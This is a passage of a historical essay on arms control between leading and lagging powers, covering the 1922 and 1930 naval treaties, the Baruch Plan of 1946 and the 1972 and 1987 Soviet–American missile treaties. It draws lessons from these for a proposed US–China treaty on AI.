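Katō seems to have judged the United States mainly by what it could build. If Tokyo had given more weight to the mood of Congress, it might have held out longer for 65 or 70 percent. That would have been risky, because a failed conference could have changed that mood. Robert Craigie, a British negotiator, made the same argument to a Japanese diplomat in 1930, warning that if talks failed, the American public would become alarmed and support large-scale construction.

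Events after 1922 support the senators' forecast. Britain and Japan built up to their limits in the restricted classes and added many ships in the unrestricted ones. The United States was free to do the same but did not want to pay. Ferris estimates that the real ratio of British, American and Japanese strength became almost 5:4:3. On this estimate, Japan had about 75 percent of American strength, more than it had asked for in 1921. The United States had also scrapped more ships than any other country, and Japan had scrapped the fewest of the three.

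### Cruisers and the London treaty of 1930

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. The British, American and Japanese navies were soon competing to build cruisers of the maximum size. The three powers met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927 but failed to agree (State Department, *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Britain offered to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to every class of warship, but at a total tonnage that no American government would pay to match. Japan wanted 70 percent of the British and American tonnage in the smaller classes.

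By 1930 all three governments had another reason to settle, because the Washington treaty had them due to start replacing their battleships in 1931, which would be expensive. British codebreakers were reading the cables of every delegation in London and learned that Japan's civilian leaders feared the replacements might cripple the economy. The British and Americans mentioned this weakness only cautiously, partly because their own treasuries wanted Japan to join the gold standard and partly because an open threat would have antagonised Tokyo.

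The compromise of 13 March 1930 gave the United States 18 heavy cruisers and Japan 12, or two thirds as many. But the Americans promised not to start three of theirs until the treaty was about to expire, so Japan would have close to 70 percent of the American number while the treaty was in force. Japan also got the same submarine tonnage as Britain and the United States, though less than its navy wanted. The three governments put off replacing their battleships until 1936. Britain agreed to scrap five old capital ships, the United States three and Japan one, the battlecruiser *Hiei*. The British and Americans later allowed Japan to keep *Hiei* as a training ship without most of its guns and armour, and Japan refitted it in time for the Second World War.

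London therefore kept the appearance of 60 percent while giving Japan most of what it had asked for. The real figure was even higher. Ferris reports that Japan's modern heavy cruisers were about 33 percent heavier than its navy admitted, because of either cheating or inexperienced design. The hidden excess was about 35,000 tons, as much as the largest battleship the Washington treaty allowed, and put Japan's smaller warships at about 76 percent of British or American strength. The British, the Americans and Japan's own civilian ministers did not know about the excess. The Washington treaty had created no inspectorate. It required each navy to report the dimensions and building dates of its new capital ships and carriers, and relied on battleships being hard to hide. Outsiders could also count cruisers, but could not easily tell how much each one weighed.

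### The backlash in Japan

The ratio split the Japanese navy into a Treaty Faction and a Fleet Faction. Both accepted that the United States had far more industry. Katō Tomosaburō and the Treaty Faction wanted to sign because they believed Japan would lose an unlimited race. His chief naval adviser in Washington, Katō Kanji, who was no relation, thought war was inevitable and that the United States would outbuild Japan once the war began, so Japan needed as many ships as possible on the first day. Katō Tomosaburō won the argument in 1921 but died in 1923, and by 1930 Katō Kanji was chief of the Naval General Staff.

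The Japanese government had made the treaty harder to defend by the way it bargained. In late 1921 it worked with the navy ministry to get newspapers to demand 70 percent, hoping to strengthen its delegates' position. Within weeks it was warning the delegates that it could not control public opinion much longer and that nationalists and military associations would gain if Japan accepted 60. Hughes had read the cables about the press campaign, so it probably impressed him less than it did the Japanese public. Newspapers also obscured what Japan had won. On 14 December, Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio* described Japan's acceptance as unconditional apart from a plea to keep *Mutsu*, although Tokyo had told its delegates that a freeze on bases was needed to balance the concession.

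The conflict became public in 1930. In London the civilian delegates negotiated the March compromise without telling the naval delegates, while the navy's codebreakers in Tokyo were reading the diplomats' messages. When the naval delegates learned of the terms, officers in Japan campaigned against them in the press. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi and Foreign Minister Shidehara Kijūrō persuaded the cabinet to accept the compromise anyway. The American and British ambassadors had pressed Shidehara to hurry, although he already agreed with them, and the press found out. Ferris judges that the pressure achieved nothing and probably increased hostility to the treaty. That November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi, who died of his wound the following year.

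In 1931 Yardley, who had lost his job when the State Department closed his bureau, published a book about the bureau's work. Japanese readers learned that Hughes had been reading their delegation's instructions while it argued for 70 percent. According to Ferris, this discredited the treaties and the liberal politicians who had signed them. If the decrypts gained the United States less than one battleship in 1921, the harm from their exposure ten years later may have outweighed that gain.

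### Why the treaty ended

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936, the earliest date the terms allowed. Any party could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice.

One explanation for the ratio's collapse is that it caused resentment in Japan. Ferris argues that the dispute over the London treaty helped lead to the Pacific War by weakening the politicians who wanted to cooperate with Britain and the United States. The unequal ratio gave their opponents a grievance that anyone could understand. The benefits of the freeze on bases were harder to see because they were docks and guns that the Americans had not built.

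The other explanation, that the treaty lasted as long as both sides found it useful, fits the dates better. Katō Kanji had objected to the treaty from the start, but Japan complied with its battleship limits for 14 years and signed a second unequal treaty in 1930. By 1934 the Depression had discredited the liberal parties, and the army had conquered Manchuria against American and British opposition. The ratio had suited Japan when it was trying to avoid war and save money, but it was of little use once Japan was preparing to defend new conquests. Resentment probably decided which faction benefited from this change, but there is less evidence that it caused the change.

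Ferris thinks the treaties were too generous to Japan. He believes the best outcome in 1930 would have been for the Japanese navy to wreck the London conference. Britain and the United States would then have signed a treaty without Japan and begun replacing their battleships, Japan would have fallen far below 60 percent, and its leaders would have understood the limits of their power. But this depends on Parliament and Congress paying for ships that many politicians did not want, and Ferris's account of the 1920s shows how unwilling the United States was to spend on its navy.

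The British government valued the freeze on bases enough to propose renewing it without the ratio. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting where American diplomats and officers discussed how to reply. Admiral William Standley said they first had to decide what they wanted to do about Pacific fortifications. The freeze lapsed with the rest of the treaty.

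## The Baruch Plan of 1946: the Soviet Union refuses to stay behind

Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 because it expected to fall further behind without a treaty. In 1946 the Soviet Union was in a weaker position than Japan had been, since only the United States had atomic bombs. But Stalin expected to catch up, and his government rejected an American plan to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under international ownership.

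The United States and the Soviet Union began with the same stated aim. At a meeting in Moscow in December 1945, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly created on 24 January 1946. The Assembly told the commission to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, with inspection to protect states that complied. The work was to proceed in stages, but the Assembly did not say who would have to give something up in the first stage.

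### The American plan

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed a committee that asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, a senior public administrator, chaired the consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and every plant able to make material for bombs. The authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own to use in response.

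The Authority would take control of raw materials first, then the plants, and finally the bombs. The United States would reveal its secrets in the same order. Acheson's committee estimated that what the United States had to reveal during the negotiations might save a capable country up to a year of a five-year effort. The Authority would not need to know how to build a bomb until the last stage. The committee also noted that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Barnard and colleagues wrote that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", because the plants and stockpiles would still be on American soil.

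The Acheson-Lilienthal Report treated the order of the steps as a separate problem from the plan's design. According to the report, the order might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work. The report therefore left the order, which was the hardest question, to the negotiator.

According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch for that job largely because Congress and conservatives approved of him. Baruch presented his version to the commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech published in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His version kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and it added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Baruch also wanted each of the five permanent members of the UN Security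 Council to give up its right to veto the Council's decisions on atomic matters. He argued that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for debate.

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over everything it knew only after the controls were operating and the punishments for violations were set. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it".

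### The Soviet reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Under his terms, which the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening, states would sign a convention not to use, make or keep atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. One committee would arrange the exchange of scientific information, and another would consider how to police the ban. Gromyko also wanted to keep the veto and let each country punish violations under its own laws.

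The two sequences would have left the two countries in very different positions along the way:

| Plan | Step | The United States would have | The Soviet Union would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium | Bombs, and the right to make more | No bombs, and no secret about its uranium |
| Baruch | The Authority takes over plants that make bomb material | Its finished bombs and its know-how | No bombs, and no right to run such plants itself |
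| Baruch | Controls work, and the United States gives up its bombs | No bombs, but experience of making them | No bombs, but a share in the Authority's knowledge and plants |
| Gromyko | States sign a ban | Bombs that it may not use or add to | No bombs, and a programme that nobody inspects |
| Gromyko | States destroy their bombs within three months | No bombs, but plants and know-how | No bombs, an uninspected programme and the larger army in Europe |
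| Gromyko | Committees work out inspection and sanctions | Whatever inspection the Soviet Union will accept | A veto over Security Council action against violators |

### Why each side saw the other's order as surrender

Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, thought the order of steps in Baruch's plan was unfair. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", since the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. The plan required it to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned these secrets and then withdrawn with little loss.

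The Soviet Union also had reason to fear what the Americans might do with the information. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb. In the late 1940s, American war planners did not know enough about the Soviet Union to choose targets, and a survey of its mines and atomic sites would have given them some.

Even by complying fully, the Soviet Union could not have made the Americans take the last step. Baruch's draft of 5 December, which Gromyko forwarded to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), let the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission decide when each stage was complete. The commission decided by majority, as its *Report to the Security Council* (1946) explains, and most of its 12 members supported the United States. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans should keep making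 bombs through most of the process.

The American objection to Gromyko's order of steps was just as serious. The United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home, and in November 1945 its intelligence officers had concluded that the Soviet Union would have far more men in a European war than the United States, Britain and France together. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, gives the Soviet threat in Europe as the reason Washington would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to give up the bomb within three months, while the Soviet Union could have continued its own programme in secret.

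Each government was therefore asking the other to act first in return for a promise. If the Soviet Union broke its word, the United States would still have had the plants and knowledge to build new bombs, whereas the Soviet Union could not have taken back what it had revealed, such as the location of its mines. A lagging state that opens itself to inspection and stops its programme first has to trust the leading state, because it will have given up most of what it could have withheld by the time the leading state has to keep its promise.

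### The vote of December 1946

In the autumn the Soviet position moved closer to the American one. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow on 12 October that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with its own inspectors. Stalin agreed two days later, adding only that atomic inspection, because it would be permanent, should be separate from inspection of other arms.

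By December the United States and the Soviet Union had officially accepted a ban on atomic weapons and some form of inspection, but they still disagreed about ownership, the veto and which step came first. Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a collection of reporting from that year, describes Gromyko renewing his demand for an early ban while the commission adopted a report that made the ban part of a complete control treaty. Ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Talks continued into 1948 without result.

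Baruch made removing the veto his main issue, which was probably a mistake. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all observed that the veto would hardly matter if a great power broke the treaty, because the other signatories would be free to respond, even by going to war. Removing it would have added little to American security, but the demand gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse, since the Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the United Nations and relied on the veto for protection.

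### What Stalin intended

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's cables with Molotov to show that both men followed the UN talks closely, but he doesn't take this as evidence that they wanted an agreement. Stalin also wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so he needed a counter-proposal that sounded reasonable. His approval of permanent inspectors is therefore weak evidence of what he would have allowed, because he expected the talks to fail, in which case he would not have to admit any.

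Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This is a late recollection, but it fits the crash programme and suggests that Stalin refused partly because of his view of Truman. That view was largely right, since Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost any hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

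The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years and two months after Baruch's speech. The Authority would have needed years to survey the world's uranium and take over the plants. By refusing the plan, Stalin may therefore have got a bomb before the Americans would have given up theirs.

Few people in Washington had expected the Soviet Union to catch up so soon. One American war plan assumed that the US nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. He also believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore quickly. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had been much closer in September 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

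The Americans therefore badly underestimated how well the Soviet Union could do without a deal. They thought they were offering a share in atomic energy to a country that would otherwise wait a decade or more for the bomb, while Stalin compared the offer with having his own bomb in a few years. He could not correct their mistake without revealing his programme to people who might attack it.

### Whether other terms could have worked

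Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. They believe success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with second place, less conflict over Europe, or leaders far more afraid of an arms race. They also doubt that any inspection could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival. Stalin was hostile to foreign missions on Soviet soil, although a later Soviet government accepted inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty.

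A fairer order was conceivable. In 1922 the three navies had stopped building at the same time, and the leader had scrapped the most ships. Unlike Baruch's plan, the one the United States presented in Moscow in December 1945 allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Washington could have offered to stop making bombs on the day the uranium survey began, and to let inspectors into American and Soviet plants at the same time.

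An early joint halt would have been a real sacrifice for the United States, which still had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. Inspectors would have discovered how small the stockpile was, which the American government considered an important secret. A halt would also have made the shortage of bombs permanent just as the army was shrinking. Truman would probably have refused for these reasons, and Stalin would probably have refused too. But the offer would have tested whether Stalin wanted any agreement at all. Baruch's plan could not test this because even a Soviet leader who sincerely wanted arms control had good reason to reject it.

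The United States could not impose its terms either. It had too few bombs, too little information about targets and a public tired of war, so its monopoly on what American officials called "the winning weapon" gave it little power to make the Soviet Union stop.

### Calls for a Baruch Plan for AI

Some advocates of an AI treaty want to try the Baruch Plan's approach again. Rufo Guerreschi founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in 2024 to persuade President Trump to lead a global treaty together with China's president, Xi Jinping. He reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called the approach "an important avenue to explore", and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested it too. Guerreschi accepts that the original plan failed and proposes a better way of negotiating.

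The history suggests that better negotiating would not help if the steps came in the same order. An AI treaty modelled on Baruch's sequence would have China declare all its chips and admit inspectors to its data centres, while American companies could keep training stronger models until a body with an American-led majority was satisfied. China would have the same reasons to refuse as the Soviet Union had, and it is much closer to the leader than the Soviet Union seemed to be in 1946.

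Other differences between AI and the bomb make a deal harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies develop AI, whereas governments controlled early atomic technology. They add that extra nuclear weapons lose much of their value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which a state has enough. But they think today's great powers know more about each other and are less completely opposed than the United States and the Soviet Union were.

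*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that AI proposals based on the plans of 1946 face some of the same obstacles, but that joint safety research is more promising. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about its permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side had to disarm or admit inspectors first, but sharing this information did not limit either side's arsenal.

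## The Soviet–American missile treaties of 1972 and 1987

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 but took two more decades to match the United States in long-range missiles. In September 1961, American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It turned down talks on missile defence in 1967, while it was still behind, and accepted strict limits in 1972, when the two countries were near parity. By 1987 it was falling behind again, this time in technology and wealth, and it agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

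### The refusal at Glassboro

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, with radars and interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. The US Army wanted one too, but Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought it would be futile because the Soviet Union could overcome it by adding offensive missiles, which cost far less than interceptors. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang recounts in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* (2021) that President Johnson approved development in December 1966 but put off deciding whether to deploy the system until he had tried to negotiate.

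Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. Benjamin Read, a senior State Department official, summarised their arms talks in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. Johnson repeatedly asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet experts, but Kosygin never gave a date. Kosygin said that offensive weapons caused far more tension than defences did. When Johnson replied that he wanted to limit both, Kosygin answered that such talks would be academic while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. McNamara's point about cost had shocked Kosygin, who saw it as a commercial approach to the problem. *Foreign Relations*, a report in Time that week, adds that Andrei Gromyko, who had opposed the Baruch Plan in 1946 and was now foreign minister, said the Soviet Union needed ABMs for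 protection against American missiles.

Kosygin didn't mention that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles, but this probably mattered more than the reasons he gave. The Nixon Foundation (2016) cites an American estimate of 900 Soviet ICBM launchers in 1968. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs, as well as 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet total was rising and the American one was not, so a freeze in 1967 would have preserved an American lead that was about to disappear. The National Security Archive (2021) notes that neither superpower would accept an "inferior" position. The Vietnam War explains less, because it was still going on when Moscow agreed to talks in 1968 and signed the treaties in 1972.

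American policy also changed after Glassboro. In September 1967 McNamara gave in to domestic pressure and announced a limited ABM system to protect American cities from future Chinese missiles. The American military saw it as the first step towards a system against the Soviet Union. Moscow agreed to negotiate about a year later. By then it had built more missiles, so a freeze would have put it at less of a disadvantage. It also had more to lose without an agreement, because the Americans were starting to build defences. The timing fits both explanations, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the talks, and President Nixon opened them in November 1969.

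### The terms of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, had no end date. It allowed each country two ABM sites with 100 launchers each, according to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. A country could protect its capital or a field of missile silos, but not its whole territory. The treaty also banned ABMs at sea, in the air and in space, restricted radars, and barred both countries from upgrading anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down ballistic missiles.

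The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these limits:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
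| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, either country could add submarine tubes up to its maximum only by retiring an equal number of older launchers, so the totals could not rise. Wu puts the Soviet total slightly lower, at 2,347. By either count, the Soviet Union could keep over a third more launchers than the United States. The agreement also banned converting silos for light ICBMs into silos for heavy ones, because the Americans worried about the size of Soviet missiles.

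Neither of the 1972 agreements provided for inspectors. Each country checked the other with its own satellites and other means, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. The Soviet delegation refused to supply any figures, so the two sides negotiated from American data and used American code names for Soviet weapons. When an American general showed a map of Soviet missile sites, his Soviet counterpart, Nikolai Ogarkov, took him aside and asked him not to do it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation did not have clearance to see it.

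### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

A bargaining chip is a weapon whose main use is to be traded away. Nixon's ABM programme, Safeguard, is the usual example, although he did not start it only for that purpose. Johnson had planned to put large radars and nuclear-armed interceptors near several big cities, and residents had protested. In March 1969 Nixon shifted the system's main purpose to defending missile silos. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control* describes a programme of up to 12 sites, with the later ones protecting populated areas. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, at first wanted a limited defence that could stop an accidental or small attack.

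*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared for the Moscow summit, acknowledged that Congress still supported Safeguard only as a bargaining chip. This gave the administration a reason to trade it soon, before Congress cut its funding.

In 1970 the United States proposed limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to the two capitals. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets to refuse, but the National Security Archive reports that their leaders had already concluded that an ABM race was not in their interest. The proposal would also let them keep the system around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger spent the next year or so backing away from the offer and asking for more sites, but they ended up with far less than they had wanted.

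In return, the United States got a freeze on offensive missiles. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 missiles a year, while the United States had no plans to add any. Five more years at that pace would have added 1,000 Soviet launchers. Congress, meanwhile, had no intention of paying for a large missile defence. Nixon therefore gave up a system he was unlikely to get and stopped a Soviet build-up he wasn't matching. Hughes had made a similar trade in 1922, when he offered Japan a freeze on Pacific bases that Congress would not have funded.

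Safeguard was a valuable bargaining chip because Soviet leaders feared American technology, regardless of what the system itself could do. Its only site, in North Dakota, began operating in October 1975 and closed in February 1976 because it had so little military value. Kissinger's office expected critics to complain about "a worthless ICBM defense and useless Washington defense that no one wants". The Senate still approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. A deputy secretary of defense, quoted in the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, called the ABM system a "catalyst" for the agreement.

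Safeguard's contribution to the 1972 agreements is still unclear. If Moscow had already decided against an ABM race, it might have accepted tight limits on missile defences even without Safeguard. But without it, Moscow would have had less reason to accept a freeze on its own offensive missiles as well.

### A lead in launchers against a lead in warheads

The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, but it left out two fields in which the United States was ahead, one of which was bombers. The United States had 576 bombers in 1969, and the Soviet Union had far fewer. Adding the American bombers to the American missiles gives 2,286, only 72 below the Soviet missile total.

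The other was the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. When the talks began, the United States had finished testing MIRVs and the Soviet Union was about to start. If the United States had put three warheads on each of its 1,054 ICBMs while Soviet missiles still carried one each, it would have had 3,162 ICBM warheads to the Soviet Union's 1,618, despite having about a third fewer silos.

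The United States had developed MIRVs partly by mistake. In the 1960s its intelligence agencies could not tell whether a new Soviet defence system near Leningrad, which they called Tallinn, was meant to stop aircraft or missiles. The Americans planned as if it could stop missiles, and their war plan assigned more than 100 extra warheads to Tallinn and the defences of Moscow. By the time they established that Tallinn could not stop missiles, the military didn't want to give MIRVs up.

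Nixon's staff considered a ban on MIRVs. Wu reports that Kissinger preferred a deal without one but wanted to satisfy supporters of disarmament at home. He therefore offered more ambitious limits first, with a demand for on-site inspection that he knew Moscow would reject, and Moscow rejected them. Since neither government wanted a ban, the agreement limited the weapons in which the Soviet Union led but not MIRVs, in which the United States led. In 1972 Kissinger's office defended the agreement on the grounds that it stopped Soviet programmes while the American MIRV programme continued.

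The Soviet Union soon built MIRVs of its own, and its missiles were much bigger. The SS-19 had three times the throw-weight (the load a missile can carry to its target) of the American Minuteman III, and the SS-18 had seven times. With MIRVs, the Soviets could use this extra capacity to carry more warheads. By the late 1970s the Americans feared that accurate Soviet warheads would soon be able to destroy all their Minuteman missiles in a surprise attack. The United States had accepted a lasting disadvantage in hardware in exchange for a technical advantage that the Soviet Union could copy within a few years. An AI power that accepted a limit on its chips because its algorithms were better would run the same risk.

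### Senator Jackson's demand for equal numbers

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator, was furious that the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. He voted for it but added an amendment requiring future agreements to be based on equality. To win his support, Nixon also promised to purge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had favoured broader limits. Its staff fell from 219 in December 1972 to 162 the following July, and only four of its 17 senior officials remained by early 1974.

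The next deal followed Jackson's rule. In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met in Vladivostok and agreed that each country could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Paul Nitze, who had resigned from the American SALT delegation, calculated that even with equal numbers, the Soviet Union would have three times as much throw-weight per missile as the United States and twice as much in total.

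Jackson's amendment therefore made it harder to trade a lead in one weapon for a lead in another, but it did not remove the inequality that worried people like Nitze. It did make an agreement easier to defend in public, which matters when a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate. Voters can compare 1,710 with 2,358 more easily than they can judge the value of a MIRV. A president who offered China a higher limit in one part of AI in return for an American advantage in another could expect the same objection to unequal limits.

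President Carter set aside the terms Ford had agreed to at Vladivostok and asked for deeper cuts, partly because his adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski wanted to do better than Kissinger. This lost some of Ford's progress and delayed the SALT II treaty until 1979. Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

### What Moscow conceded in 1987

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could reach western Europe but not the United States. Vitaly Kataev, a Soviet defence official, later said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had made the decision without asking experts, under strong pressure from the factories. In response, the NATO allies decided in 1979 to negotiate about the SS-20s while preparing to put American Pershing II and Tomahawk missiles in Europe. In 1981 President Reagan offered not to deploy the American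 missiles if the Soviet Union destroyed its own. Moscow rejected this "zero option", and when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983 it walked out of the talks.

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, call it a "hugely unequal agreement". Gorbachev had given way on every major issue:

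| Issue | Earlier Soviet position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles to destroy | No to the zero option | 1,846 Soviet missiles, 846 American |
| British and French missiles | Count them on the Western side | Left out |
| Soviet missiles in Asia | Keep up to 100 warheads | None |
| The SS-23, a short-range missile | Outside the treaty, with a tested range of 400 km | All 239 destroyed |
| American missile defence | No INF deal without limits on it | No limits |
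| Inspection | No foreign inspectors | Inspectors on Soviet territory |

Inspections were the sharpest break with the past in *The INF Treaty* (1987). Article XI gave each country the right to inspect sites in the other country and in the countries that hosted the other's missiles. A history of the US inspection agency on the Federation of American Scientists website records that American inspectors watched every Soviet missile being destroyed. The Soviet Union had to eliminate more than 900 shorter-range missiles in the first 18 months.

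Moscow had long refused to sign anything without limits on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan announced in 1983 to defend the whole United States against missiles, partly from space. The Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where the two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons, failed over this demand. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to drop the demand. Yakovlev argued that Reagan would soon leave office, and that only a quick INF treaty could lead to a larger agreement on long-range missiles before then. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, agreed the next day.

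Giving up the SS-23, which Russians call the Oka, caused the most anger in the Soviet Union. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told Gorbachev in April 1987 that the United States would deploy a similar missile in Europe if the Oka stayed. Gorbachev complained that the Americans kept demanding concessions and did not treat his country as a great power. "I'm weeping for you," Shultz replied. Gorbachev gave way in a meeting from which he had excluded Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. Akhromeyev joined when the meeting turned to other subjects, and the next day's newspapers gave the impression that he had been there throughout.

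The defence minister, Marshal Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". A few weeks later, a young West German flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, which gave Gorbachev the chance to dismiss Sokolov. Officers who went on criticising the concession faced party discipline. Their complaint was weaker than it sounded, because internal papers from October 1987 show that a version of the Oka could fly 600 kilometres and recommend hiding this from the Americans. The dispute has lasted even so, and *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024), an article in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, still discussed the unequal cuts and the loss of the Oka.

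### What Moscow got

Counting missiles makes the treaty look worse for the Soviet Union than it was. The Pershing II could hit Soviet territory within minutes of launch, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". None of the missiles he gave up could reach the United States. Some American experts thought the Pershing lacked the range and accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership, but officials in Moscow did not believe them. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, also agreed to give up his country's older Pershing IA missiles. Akhromeyev's colleagues objected to losing the Oka, but many supported the treaty because it removed the American weapons they feared most.

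The SS-20s were also worth less to the Soviet Union than their number suggests. Soviet war plans had called for troops to advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of them would die of radiation sickness. If neither side had nuclear missiles in Europe, the Soviet Union's larger army would be a greater advantage.

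Other benefits were less certain. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and *Soviet Foreign Policy under Gorbachev* lists access to capital and advanced technology among the things he needed from Washington. He also saw the treaty as the first step towards ending the Cold War. The return Yakovlev had promised did not arrive in time, because the two governments did not finish the treaty on long-range missiles while Reagan was in office. The internal papers of October 1987 also suggested proposing a lower limit of 400 kilometres, which would have covered the American Lance-2 missile, but the final text kept the limit at 500.

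### American pressure or Gorbachev's own aims

One view is that the United States forced these concessions by deploying missiles and starting an arms race that Moscow could not afford. The deployment clearly mattered. In 1981 Reagan offered only to hold back missiles he had not yet deployed, and Moscow refused. By 1987 Moscow could get deployed Pershings removed from Germany by accepting much the same terms. Shultz's threat to match the Oka worked in a similar way. As for the cost of the arms race, Huan Xiang, a leading Chinese strategist, told the Los Angeles Times in December 1987 that economic trouble had driven both superpowers to negotiate (*Beijing Official Sees a 'New Stage' for U.S.-Chinese-Soviet Relations*).

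Pressure explains the timing less well. The Pershings arrived and Reagan announced SDI in 1983, but Moscow conceded nothing for the next two years and changed course only under a new leader. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" by making Soviet leaders dig in for a long confrontation.

Savranskaya and Blanton find that Gorbachev held out while he feared SDI and dropped his demand once the fear had faded. Soviet physicists, including Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, had persuaded him that SDI would probably not work, and two summits had led him to trust Reagan more. This is evidence against the pressure theory, which predicts that Moscow would give way while it was most afraid.

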